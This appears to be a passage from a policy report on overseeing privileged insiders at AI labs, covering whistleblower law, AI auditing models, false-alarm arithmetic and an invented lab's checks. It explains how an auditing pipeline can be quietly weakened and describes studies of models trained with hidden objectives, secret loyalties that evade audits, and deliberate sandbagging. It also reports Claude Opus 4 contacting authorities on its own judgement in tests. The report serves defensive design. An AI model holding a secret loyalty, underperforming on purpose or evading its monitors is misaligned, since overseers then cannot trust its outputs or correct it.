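California has since passed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects all employees who report violations of it. For reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, it protects only "covered employees", whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute finds this definition ambiguous, so an insider-risk analyst can't be sure that it includes her. The act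 doesn't protect employees whose contracts fall under another state's law.

The threshold is also high, since a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Stolen model weights might meet it, but an overdue review would not. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), an employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. A California State Assembly analysis notes that legislators removed contractors from the protections, so a contractor like Snowden would again be unprotected.

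Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. The California Legislature's *SB 53* withholds the summary from any officer or director accused in the report, a safeguard that would have been appropriate at Trenchant.

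A lab can choose to extend the law's reach by putting its quarterly figures into its published safety framework. The act forbids materially false statements about whether a large developer follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A knowingly false figure would then probably violate the act, and any employee covered by California law would be protected in reporting it. That protection may matter more than the fine, which is at most $1 million.

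Federal protection doesn't exist yet. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and an unreviewed break-glass account fits that description well. It would also cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to the public, even if no law forbids them. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators whom labs contract to test their models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. An employee who reported that a lab had given a false figure under California's act might therefore have no federal protection.

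The bill dates from May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September and that it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That bill was unfinished in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, also has a section against retaliation.

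Until Congress acts, a lab could promise in its employment contracts not to punish anyone, including a contractor, who takes evidence of a false figure to the outside body that receives the reports. Staff would have more reason to believe the promise if that body, rather than the lab, decided whether a dismissal was retaliation.

### The case against publishing

Publication can help attackers. A foreign intelligence service could learn how many people have privileged access and might be recruited, and a large review backlog suggests that no one would check a recruit's actions for weeks. Delaying publication reduces the second danger, because the backlog may be gone by the time the figures appear. It does little about the first, so a lab might give the number of people as a range. The most dangerous reader is probably an insider, who already knows most of this.

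A lab with bad figures also benefits from secrecy. ODNI says that it often can't explain why a statistic changed without revealing sensitive information, and the public can't check this. A lab could let its outside auditor judge such omissions, as Anthropic let METR judge its redactions.

Publishing these figures can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a lab with 50 managers reports that it dismissed one for misuse of access. If only two managers left that quarter, colleagues will suspect both, though one may have resigned to look after a parent. The lab can reduce the harm by combining four quarters and counting only cases in which the appeal has ended. At Trenchant, a figure published early would have counted the innocent developer's dismissal as a success. The lab should also publish how many accusations it later withdrew.

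The hardest objection is that published numbers become targets. An executive who wants fewer break-glass uses can grant standing permissions instead, as in the sample table. Worse, an engineer might hesitate to use the emergency account in a real emergency because her team has promised to keep the number down. The lab shouldn't tie bonuses to these figures. It can publish pairs of measures that are hard to manipulate together, such as break-glass uses and standing permissions, and let the auditor choose one extra figure after each quarter ends, so no one can prepare for it.

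### Who compiles the figures

If a lab regularly publishes figures on how privileged access was used, readers can learn that emergency access has doubled or that reviews are late without relying on an auditor to tell them. They still have to trust whoever defines a "use" and a "review", because that person can make the figures look better without falsifying any log entries. An outside body could set the definitions and, whenever one changes, require the lab to publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a year.

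The figures are still useful only if the logs are complete and readers compare one quarter with the next. Few people will do this for a dull table, and most of those who do can't inspect the logs or force the lab to answer. They have to trust that the auditor has checked the totals against the records, or that an employee who knew the totals were false would feel safe enough to say so.

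## Using AI systems to audit administrators

Few outsiders will study a lab's quarterly figures, and no human auditor could read all the activity behind them. If a lab has a million sessions a month and each takes fifteen minutes to read, reading them all would take about 1,560 full-time staff. An auditing model, an AI system that reads records of staff activity and flags suspicious conduct, could read every session. It doesn't get tired, and it has no personal ties to the security team. It would read both the session in which the analyst's friend copied forty gigabytes and the session in which the analyst closed the alert.

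At least one lab is planning something like this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of "eyes on everything" in its internal AI development by January 2027. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI.

### From a log entry to a decision

The table follows the friend's session through a typical pipeline. The scores are invented.

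| Step | What happens | Who could quietly disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The log store joins the records of the copying into one session | An engineer who leaves out a server, or a field such as file size |
| Instructions | A written policy tells the model what to treat as suspicious | Anyone who can edit the policy to call large copies normal |
| Scoring | The model rates the session 87 out of 100 and gives a reason | Whoever runs the model and can substitute a weaker one, or whoever trained it |
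| Threshold | The software raises an alert because the score is above 80 | Anyone who can raise the limit to 90 |
| Routing | The alert goes to the analyst on duty | Anyone who can redirect alerts to a friend or an unread mailbox |
| Human decision | The analyst closes the alert or opens a case | The analyst |
| Retraining | Engineers use closed alerts as examples of harmless activity | Anyone who closes alerts wrongly or picks the examples |

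A model retrained on analysts' decisions can learn their mistakes. When the analyst closes the alert about her friend, she also creates a training example in which copying restricted files at 1 a.m. is labeled harmless. After enough such examples, the model may stop flagging this kind of copying, and there will be no closed alert for anyone to recheck. The lab should retrain the model only on closures that a second person has confirmed.

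A pipeline can also weaken without anyone intending it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI. They found that labs face steady pressure to trim rules that have never flagged anything and to grant more exceptions. Some duties also have no publicly named owner. The analysis relies on public descriptions and concerns the monitoring of AI agents, but a team that monitors people would face much the same pressures.

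Anthropic recently stopped routinely reviewing a sample of its training data for consistency with its written principles for Claude, because the check had found nothing that other reviews had missed. That may well have been sensible. But a check for theft would also find nothing in most months, so a lab shouldn't drop one merely for that reason.

Small gaps in coverage matter more when an insider can choose them. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. If a lab covered the same share of a million staff sessions, it would miss 1,000. If those sessions were missed at random, they would rarely include a theft, but an administrator who could choose which sessions were missed could include his own.

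### A thousand false alarms

Suppose ten of the million sessions are improper, and the model flags 90 per cent of those and only 0.1 per cent of the proper ones. It would raise nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine.

If k of N sessions are improper, and the model flags a share d of those and a share f of the rest, the genuine share of alerts is dk / (dk + f(N − k)). Suppose ten of a million sessions are improper and the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent. Better detection hardly helps, because even perfect detection would produce only ten genuine alerts among about 1,010. For half the alerts to be genuine at 90 per cent detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

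The model is still very useful, because a flagged session has about a 1 in 112 chance of being improper, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a session chosen at random. But people have to clear the alerts, and at fifteen minutes each this takes about 250 hours a month, or between one and two full-time analysts. These analysts are also overseers, and one who closed every alert unread would be right 99 per cent of the time.

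The lab could add more models to filter the alerts. Anthropic monitors its coding agents with a layered pipeline, and people there review roughly thirty summaries a week, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, people would need about 34 weeks to clear one month of the example's alerts. Each extra filter makes the work more manageable but adds a threshold that someone can change.

The table shows how a higher threshold can look like progress. The detection rates are again invented.

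| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 6 | 100 | 5.7% |
| 30% | 0.001% | 3 | 10 | 23% |

An engineer who moves the lab from the first row to the second can truthfully report that he has cut the analysts' work by nearly 90 per cent and made each alert six times as likely to be genuine. But the change also makes the model miss three more improper sessions a month, which could include one of his own.

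Analysts may also defer to the model. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that people who review an AI agent's code tend to accept the agent's own explanation of it. An analyst could make the same mistake with the auditing model's reasons, so she should look at the underlying activity before reading them.

### Tracing leaks and finding a hidden recorder

OpenAI reportedly uses AI to look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays an account from the technology publication The Information, which cites one unnamed source. When a news article reveals internal matters, OpenAI's security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search staff email, Slack messages and documents. It finds files or channels that contain the information and lists who had access. It is unclear whether this has caught anyone.

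A list of people who could open a leaked document is a weak basis for suspicion. If 200 people could open it and one of them leaked it, each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being the leaker before the lab considers any other evidence. People whose jobs require them to read widely will also appear on many such lists.

A more recent case led to an arrest. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with illegally using a device to intercept conversations. *Here's what we know about the man* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his lawyer has denied suggestions of foreign subterfuge.

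OpenAI said it identified the employee, an engineer, by using its models to understand the recording device and where it had come from. La Nación's *OpenAI descubrió un dispositivo espía en sus oficinas* (2026) notes that the company did not explain how. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) cites camera footage of him near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. The complaint also alleges that he asked a chatbot how to build such a recorder.

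In Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, the security adviser Adam Pilton argues that a person rather than AI probably did the key investigation, and points out that the story is good marketing for OpenAI. Even if the models did most of the work, one success doesn't show how often the same method would identify the wrong person. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published error rates for its monitoring of staff, so a lab that builds such a system will have to measure its own.

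### Who controls the auditing model

Whoever controls the auditing model's weights, training data, instructions and thresholds can change its behaviour, and so can the company that supplies it. Most employers buy such a model, but an AI lab will probably use its own, so the engineers who train the model will be among the people it monitors.

Administrators could give the AI system that audits them what Davidson and colleagues call a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person's interests while appearing to work normally. A chief executive could direct the company's AI systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which could then pass it on to the generation after.

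Even a slight loyalty to one executive would do harm in an auditing model. The model could score everyone else's sessions correctly and give that executive's sessions low suspicion scores. The lab would still see a steady flow of sensible alerts, so it would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

A model might instead report the people who control it, which would make it a little like one of Hurwicz's intervenors. Anthropic said in 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities or the press in tests where it was shown serious wrongdoing, given the means to send messages and told to act boldly. Those tests don't show what a newer model would do if an executive had told it to ignore his conduct.

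Letting a model contact outsiders on its own judgement would also be risky. With the error rates in the example, it could make about 1,000 false accusations a month. A safer design sends the model's alerts to a fixed list of recipients that no single executive can change.

### Experiments on finding hidden objectives

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective that developers had trained into a model. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and search its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

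The experiment suggests that access matters a great deal, but it can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. The training data also included documents describing the flaws. A real saboteur would try not to leave such documents for an auditor to find.

In *AuditBench*, a later and larger study, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 35.5 per cent of the time in ordinary conversation and 58 per cent with the best tool, which gave the model many fragments of text to continue.

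The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time when a model had learned from documents describing its behaviour. When a model had learned from examples and been trained more strongly against confessing, the tool's advantage largely disappeared. A saboteur would presumably choose the second method. The investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and none of the tools let it search the training data, so a stronger investigator with more access might do better.

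*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform and concluded that people were still better than automated auditors at detecting them. That conclusion is based on ten models and one team of human auditors, and it may already be out of date.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) report the closest experiment to a corrupt auditing model in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models to encourage users with extreme views to commit acts such as sabotage when these would help a particular politician. The models did this in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and otherwise behaved almost exactly like ordinary models. None of five questioning methods revealed the loyalty unless the auditor knew who the politician was, and even then the highest success rate was 17 per cent.

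Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how concerning 100 random training examples were. It picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than when the share was higher. At 3 per cent, a sample of 100 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one harmful example.

A careful saboteur might use far fewer harmful examples. The paper cites earlier work in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a simpler kind of hidden behaviour in models of moderate size. If a training set had 250 harmful examples among a million, a random sample of 100 would include one only 2.5 per cent of the time, so the lab would have to screen the whole set. With the error rates from the session example, this would produce 225 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, which people would again have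 to clear.

Unlike these auditors, a lab can list the people whom a corrupt auditing model might protect. It can take one suspicious session, substitute the name of each person with privileged access, and have the model score every version. If 249 versions score about 87 and one scores 12, the lab should find out why. This test would miss a loyalty that depends on something other than the name, such as a code word in a file name.

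### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A second model from another company | A blind spot that one supplier built in | Sessions that neither model receives |
| Instructions that the board holds or publishes | Quiet changes to the policy or threshold | Bad instructions that the board approved |
| Alerts copied to an outsider | Alerts that someone closed wrongly or misrouted | Sessions that raised no alert |
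| Planted tests | A failure at almost any step | An exemption for someone whose account nobody tests |

A second model can reduce false alarms or guard against a corrupt first model, but it is hard to do both. If each model had the error rates in the example and their errors were independent, both would flag about eight of the ten improper sessions and one innocent one. In practice, both would wrongly flag many of the same odd but innocent sessions. More seriously, if the lab acts only when both models flag a session, either supplier can protect a thief by keeping its model from raising an alert. If the lab acts when either model flags a session, it catches nearly all ten improper sessions but has about 2,000 false alarms to clear. As a compromise, analysts could handle the sessions that both models flag, while an outside auditor samples those flagged by only one.

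The lab may not want another company to hold its staff records. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a service in which Anthropic's system flags possible misuse of Claude, while the customer keeps the relevant prompts and responses in its own cloud storage and investigates the alerts itself. The service is for Anthropic's customers and doesn't monitor lab staff, but a lab could ask the supplier of its second model for similar terms.

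Publishing the full instructions would show thieves what the model looks for, so the board should probably hold them instead. The lab can send witnesses a hash of the instructions and threshold, and require the board's approval for any change. It also needs to know that the approved model did the scoring. In October 2026, Anthropic reported building a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Such a check could reveal that someone had substituted a weaker auditing model, but not that the approved model was already corrupt.

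The software should copy each alert to the outsider before any analyst sees it. The outsider could then recheck closed alerts as an internal auditor would. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers propose a similar arrangement for monitoring AI agents, in which the public would see redacted indicators and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, would see the complete data.

Planted tests can show that the pipeline has weakened even if nobody knows why. Suppose the lab stages twenty violations a month and the model normally detects 90 per cent of them. If a higher threshold cut detection to 60 per cent, the model would catch about twelve. With detection still at 90 per cent, a result that low would occur only about once in 2,400 months, so the lab would know within a month that something had changed. Some tests should use executives' accounts, since those are the most likely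 to be exempt.

A lab that can implement only two of these safeguards should probably start with planted tests and copied alerts. Both check what the system does, so nobody needs to understand the model's internals to use them.

### More power over staff

Automated auditing could give whoever controls it more power over staff than human auditors had. An executive who wanted to know which employees had criticised him in private messages would once have needed many people to read them, and some might have refused or warned their colleagues. With a model, he might need only one administrator willing to run a query.

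False alarms add to this power. If 2,000 employees produce the million sessions, each has about 500 a month and can expect six false alerts a year. A manager looking for a reason to dismiss a critic would usually have one within a few months. The accused employee may also find it hard to respond. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed told The Wall Street Journal that they never got a written explanation. A model's score could make an unexplained accusation look more objective than it is.

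Such monitoring can also discourage staff from talking to auditors, as the OpenAI dismissals may have done. An employee who knows that a model reads every message may hesitate to use even an approved channel.

An AI model may protect privacy better than human analysts do. If people open only the sessions it flags, they read about 1,000 out of a million, and the rest won't become gossip. The lab can also log every question people ask the model, but not what an analyst remembers.

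The objection is strongest when the controller can ask the model anything about anyone, and much weaker when the model checks only privileged sessions against instructions the board has approved. A lab should keep these two uses separate. A board committee should have to approve each open-ended search, such as a leak inquiry, and the lab should record the exact question in the protected log. After a few months, the lab should delete scores that led to no case, and nobody should lose a job because of a score without seeing the evidence behind it. The oversight board that Stix and colleagues recommend could also approve these searches, if it didn't answer to the executives who request them.

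### The people behind the model

With an auditing model, a lab no longer depends on someone happening to read the right session, but it still has to trust the engineers who collect the records, the analysts who clear about 1,000 alerts a month, and the directors who approve the model's instructions. Some of those directors may not understand the instructions well.

The people who trained the model are the hardest to check. The experiments suggest that an auditor needs the training data to have a good chance of finding a hidden loyalty, so the lab should keep that data in a protected record from the start and let an outside auditor search it. The auditor would still depend on the training engineers for a complete copy, and those engineers may also have access to the weights that the auditing model is supposed to protect.

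## Combining the methods and judging the result

Every method of oversight leaves someone trusted, but a lab can combine the methods so that one checks the people on whom another relies.

### Official guidance on insider-risk programmes

US government agencies that use classified networks have had to do something like this since 2011, when President Obama ordered each of them to set up an insider-threat programme. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains his order and the minimum standards that followed.

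Insider threat programmes on classified networks must be able to record staff keystrokes, capture their screens and read the full text of their emails and chats, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024). The guide also describes ways to oversee the people who do this monitoring. Reviewers come from an organisation unaffiliated with the programme, and a lawyer or inspector general's representative who sits on the programme's working group takes no part in the reviews. Some agencies review each other's programmes, and several have supervisors, peers or third-party staff check their monitoring analysts' work. The task force also advises programmes not to share the details of their monitoring rules with the IT staff who install the software, because those staff include the most privileged users.

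The National Insider Threat Task Force drew on its assessments of more than 97 agencies to write the guide, so the guide is good evidence of what established programmes do. It is weaker evidence of what works, because the assessments measured compliance with the standards. The task force said it would add measures of effectiveness later.

The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, from the CERT researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends that insider risk programmes undergo yearly self-assessments and assessments by an outside body. It warns that unscrupulous members can use a programme to accuse colleagues falsely or to hide wrongdoing, including their own.

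In January 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also advises private companies, published guidance encouraging organisations to assemble multidisciplinary insider threat teams. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) describes the guidance as relevant well beyond critical infrastructure. CISA's revised guide of September also recommends multidisciplinary governance groups, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). A lawyer, an HR manager and an engineer will probably notice more together than three engineers would. But they will also share responsibility for the programme's decisions, so somebody else should review the programme.

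A company without classified contracts doesn't have to follow the federal standards. Defence contractors must run insider-threat programmes, and DCSA's *Insider Threat* says the agency, which supervises their security, is developing a way to evaluate those programmes. This is a useful precedent for government review of a private company's monitors. None of the plan's five headings is oversight of the monitors, though programme management could include it.

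### A design for an invented lab

Suppose a lab's staff produce a million sessions a month. Its insider-risk team has twelve people: a head, eight analysts and three engineers who write the detection rules. Ten administrators manage accounts and run the log store. Internal audit has four people, and an outside evaluator assigns two people to this work. A committee of three independent directors, with its own technical adviser, oversees them all.

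| Party | Records it holds | Who reviews it | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-risk team | Case files and detection rules | Internal audit | The head of security, but only the committee can remove the team's head or anyone with an open case |
| Administrators | Accounts and the log store | Insider-risk team | The head of IT, but only the committee can remove the chief administrator |
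| Internal audit | Its rechecks, and a log of the insider-risk team's searches | Evaluator | The committee |
| Evaluator | Its own notes and findings | Its own managers | The committee, after 30 days' notice and written reasons to the trustee |
| Committee | Approvals of open-ended searches | Evaluator | Shareholders |
| Trustee and five witnesses | An encrypted copy of the log (trustee) and root hashes (witnesses) | Evaluator | The committee, with the signatures of four witnesses |

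The chief executive can put pressure on the heads of security and IT, who report to him, but he can't remove a reviewer.

**Records.** Every minute, the log store sends a new root hash to five witnesses: an insurer, a regulator, a university, a law firm and a rival lab. Readers require signatures from four of the five. Every server also sends internal audit a numbered signal each minute.

An auditing model scores every session under instructions that the committee holds. The software copies each alert to internal audit before an analyst sees it. The insider-risk team closes about 1,200 alerts a month, of which 60 involve model weights or other restricted files. Internal audit rechecks all 60 within five working days and a random tenth of the rest at the end of the month. That makes 174 rechecks a month, or about 44 hours' work at fifteen minutes each. The evaluator repeats a random tenth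 of those rechecks. Before each draw, internal audit sends the witnesses a hash of the list to be sampled, and then internal audit and the evaluator each contribute a secret number to the random seed. Internal audit and the evaluator also each stage ten violations a quarter without telling the other.

**Rotation.** Analysts change areas every two years, and each newcomer rereads her predecessor's closed alerts about restricted files. The team's head serves a single four-year term. Each internal auditor stops reviewing the team after three years, and the evaluator has one five-year contract.

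Each quarter, the lab publishes the previous quarter's figures for emergency access, standing permissions, overturned closures, staged violations caught, and people whose messages the team read. Internal audit compiles the figures, and the evaluator checks them against the log.

### An analyst closes an alert about a friend

At 1 a.m. on a Monday, a researcher copies forty gigabytes of restricted files to a laptop. The model raises an alert, and at 9 a.m. the analyst, who is his friend, closes it as expected work activity.

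Because the files are restricted, internal audit has to recheck the decision to close the case, and the seed assigns the recheck to one of the auditors. By the following Monday, she has found that no approved request explains the copying. She reports this to the committee and to the head of insider risk, who reopens the case and gives it to someone else.

The compulsory recheck catches the closure within a week. To defeat it, the analyst would have to collude with the assigned auditor, and there would still be a one in ten chance that the evaluator repeated the recheck. If that did not catch the closure either, the analyst's successor would reread the alert within two years.

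The design is weaker for ordinary files, because internal audit rechecks only a tenth of those closures. If a friend set off one such alert a month, internal audit would have a 72 per cent chance of rechecking at least one within a year. If auditors recognised only two thirds of bad closures, the chance of catching at least one would fall to 56 per cent.

A week is also far too long to wait when model weights are stolen, so anyone who wants to copy weights out of their store must first get approval from both an administrator and a research manager.

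### The head of insider risk looks for the evaluator's sources

The head of the insider-risk team wants to know who told the evaluator that his team closes alerts unread. An open-ended search needs the committee's approval, so he files his searches under an old leak case instead.

If the head of the team searches for the names of the evaluator's staff, the software notifies the committee's adviser the same day. He might avoid the alert by searching for employees whose badges opened doors near the evaluator's office. But internal audit reads all his searches every month, because the head of a team should rarely need to run any.

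He could ask an analyst to run the searches. Internal audit samples 5 per cent of analysts' searches, so an inquiry that took twenty would have a 64 per cent chance of having at least one sampled. After 90 days, internal audit also tells everyone whose records the team read what kind of case it was, unless the committee has agreed to a delay. An employee who spoke to the evaluator and then learns that she was part of a leak inquiry has good reason to complain.

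The log of searches and the notices to staff therefore expose him after between one day and three months. To escape both, he would need an administrator to give him an account that the log doesn't cover. If he used a logged account, he would need help from both the auditor who reads the searches and whoever sends the notices.

Obama's order prohibits this kind of search in federal programmes, which may not try to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. CERT's standard advice is to request logs on more people than the suspect, and to use random audits as cover for requests made during an inquiry. This is sensible when the suspect is a thief, but it would also help the head pass off his search as routine. Before searching logs in this way, the team should have to record its real purpose in a note and send a hash of the note to the witnesses.

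The lab also has to keep complaints away from the team. The National Insider Threat Task Force lists equal-opportunity complaints among useful personnel records. In CERT's example, internal audit and the confidential reporting channel supply data to the programme. In the invented lab, internal audit, the reporting channel and the evaluator send the team nothing that identifies a source.

The head may already have the names by the time the search is found. The committee should warn anyone he identified and keep him out of any decision about their jobs.

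### The chief executive orders a cover-up

The chief executive wants a private copy of an unreleased model. He tells the head of insider risk and the chief administrator that it is for a secret government project and must not appear in the records. Another administrator bypasses the two-department approval, and the analyst on duty agrees to ignore any alert.

The insider-risk team and the administrators normally check each other, but here both are following the same order. How they can be detected depends on how they hide the copying.

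| How they hide it | What exposes it | After how long | Who else would have to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the log entries afterwards | A consistency proof fails | A minute or two | At least three of the five witnesses |
| Stop logging on the server beforehand | The numbered signals stop reaching internal audit | Minutes | The internal auditor on duty |
| Record it as emergency maintenance | Internal audit rechecks every emergency access to restricted files | Five working days | The assigned internal auditor |
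| Use a server that is on none of the lab's lists | The evaluator compares the cloud provider's invoices with the list of servers that send logs | Up to three months | The evaluator's two staff |

The last method is the most likely choice for people who can plan ahead. One of the four staff may report the order long before the evaluator's quarterly check. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 59 per cent. At 10 per cent each, that chance falls to 34 per cent. The lower figure is more likely if the lab lets its head of insider risk hunt for the evaluator's sources.

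If the copying is discovered, the chief executive might still win the argument that follows. He will tell the committee that the project is too sensitive to discuss. The committee gives him seven days to justify that claim in writing, as the law requires of the CIA's Director, and lets the evaluator reply. If two of the three directors accept a false explanation, the evaluator's contract still allows it to publish its objection. To keep the copying secret, he would therefore need his four staff and the evaluator's two to stay silent, and two directors to support him if anyone else reported it.

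### The methods compared

| Method | Abuse it catches | Whom it leaves trusted | Cost | First sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected records | Deleting or rewriting entries | Whoever decides what machines record | Low once built, but absent witnesses can stall the log | Staff dismiss failed proofs as glitches |
| Rival teams | A cover-up by one team | The teams' shared superior, and whoever settles disputes | Another team's salaries | Serious findings become rarer on both sides at once |
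| Random review and planted tests | Repeated misuse, and reviewers who don't read | Whoever plans the tests | About 44 hours a month for rechecks in the invented lab, plus staging | Reviewers catch all of one planner's tests but few of the other's |
| Rotation | Long-running favours and buried cases | Whoever sets the schedule | About 8 per cent of the team's time with two-year posts | Successors reopen nothing |
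| Outside auditors | Abuse that managers tolerate | The people who can end the contract | About $300,000 a year for each auditor | The lab delays interviews or narrows access |
| Protected overseers | Abuse by senior people | Whoever appoints and can remove them | A senior salary and a small staff | A post stays empty |
| Publication | Trends, such as emergency access becoming routine | Whoever defines and compiles the figures | Little money, but some help to attackers | A figure improves suddenly, or its definition changes |
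| AI auditors | Suspicious sessions that nobody would have read | Whoever trains the model or sets the threshold | About 250 hours a month to clear false alarms | Alerts fall after someone changes the rules |

A lab with a small budget should probably start with protected records, because most of the other methods depend on them. Next it should appoint one reviewer whom the chief executive can't dismiss. An auditing model can come later, because without independent reviewers, it would only send more alerts to people the lab has no way to check.

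### When one person controls every reviewer

Suppose each of the eight methods has a 50 per cent chance of exposing an abuse. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.6 per cent. Now suppose one executive appoints, pays or can dismiss everyone who operates the methods, and there is a one in ten chance that he is behind the abuse and disables them all. The overall chance falls to 89.6 per cent. Adding a ninth method under his control would raise it only to 89.8 per cent, while removing his control would restore it to 99.6 per cent.

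He can weaken oversight without bribing anyone. He can merge two teams, promote an inconvenient analyst, postpone the evaluator's visit, choose friendlier witnesses or raise the model's threshold, and each of these can pass for ordinary management. He may not even have to act, because reviewers who know that he controls their jobs may avoid awkward questions. Inspectors general appointed since the dismissals of 2025 presumably know that they could be dismissed too.

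Official guidance offers limited protection here. CERT found that programmes have the fewest complications and work best when they report directly to the organisation's leader, because other executives then cooperate and give them the data they need. But CERT observed how well programmes run, not whether they could investigate the leader. Under the federal minimum standards, the agency head appoints the official who runs the programme and designates the people who review it. The task force also assesses federal agencies from outside, but a private lab has to create an equivalent.

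CERT's advice is still reasonable for the insider-risk team's daily work. The team can report to the chief executive as long as its reviewers don't.

To find a shared superior, someone judging the oversight can list who appoints, pays and can dismiss each reviewer, then cross out everyone who depends on the same person. In the invented lab, crossing out the chief executive's subordinates removes the insider-risk team and the administrators but leaves internal audit, the evaluator and the committee. If the chief executive is also a founder with most of the votes, he can replace the directors, and the new ones can dismiss internal audit and the evaluator. Only the trustee and witnesses would be left, and of these only the regulator can order the lab to do anything. The lab could give the trustee a veto over removing those directors, but the founder would have to agree.

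### When more oversight does harm

In the invented lab, the 22 people in the insider-risk team and the administrator group would have sensitive access anyway. Internal audit, the evaluator's staff and the committee's adviser add seven more. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of selling what they know, the chance that at least one will rises from 20 to 25 per cent. To limit this danger, CERT suggests that many departments contribute data but only a small core team receives and analyses it. CERT also warns that nobody can fully retract an allegation, so an innocent suspect could suffer more harm when more reviewers know about the case.

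Oversight can also slow urgent repairs. If each of fifty emergency accesses a quarter had to wait 20 minutes for a second approver, the lab would lose about 17 hours in total. Even if that total seems tolerable, an engineer who has had to wait for approval during a serious outage will ask for standing permission. The invented lab lets emergency access start immediately and reviews it afterwards, but copying weights or turning off a log needs approval first.

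The loss of honest reports may be the most serious harm, because it is hard to see. CERT warns that staff who see the programme as an adversary may hide their behaviour or stop reporting colleagues. The task force reports that in espionage cases, some employees said only after an arrest that they had noticed a colleague's suspicious conduct. It suggests that some may have feared being called a "snitch". Neither CERT nor the task force gives a figure for this effect, so a lab should track how many reports staff make each quarter and whether they go to the security team, the hotline or the evaluator.

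### Questions for judging a design

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Who appoints, pays and can dismiss each reviewer? | Contracts, budgets and board minutes, since an organisation chart may leave out who really decides |
| Would an outsider notice a deleted log entry? | A witness's own record of a drill in which a proof failed |
| Which servers and accounts send no logs? | Cloud invoices and the list of log sources, for comparison |
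| Who rechecks closed alerts, and who picks them? | The last three samples, their seeds, and the number of closures overturned |
| Do reviewers catch staged violations? | Results for each planner, with plans that match the witnesses' hashes |
| Could the security team look for people who talk to auditors? | The log of the team's searches, with the case that justified each one |
| Has a reviewer ever found against a senior person? | The finding, what the lab did about it, and where the reviewer works now |
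| What has the oversight cost? | Waiting times for emergency access, the number of standing permissions, and the number of staff reports |

The judge should choose the dates and samples herself, and get the invoices and witness records directly from the outsiders who hold them. She can also interview the head of insider risk, the chief administrator and the head of internal audit separately, and ask whom they would tell if the chief executive ordered a cover-up. If they all name someone who works for him, then regardless of the contracts, the design has a shared superior.
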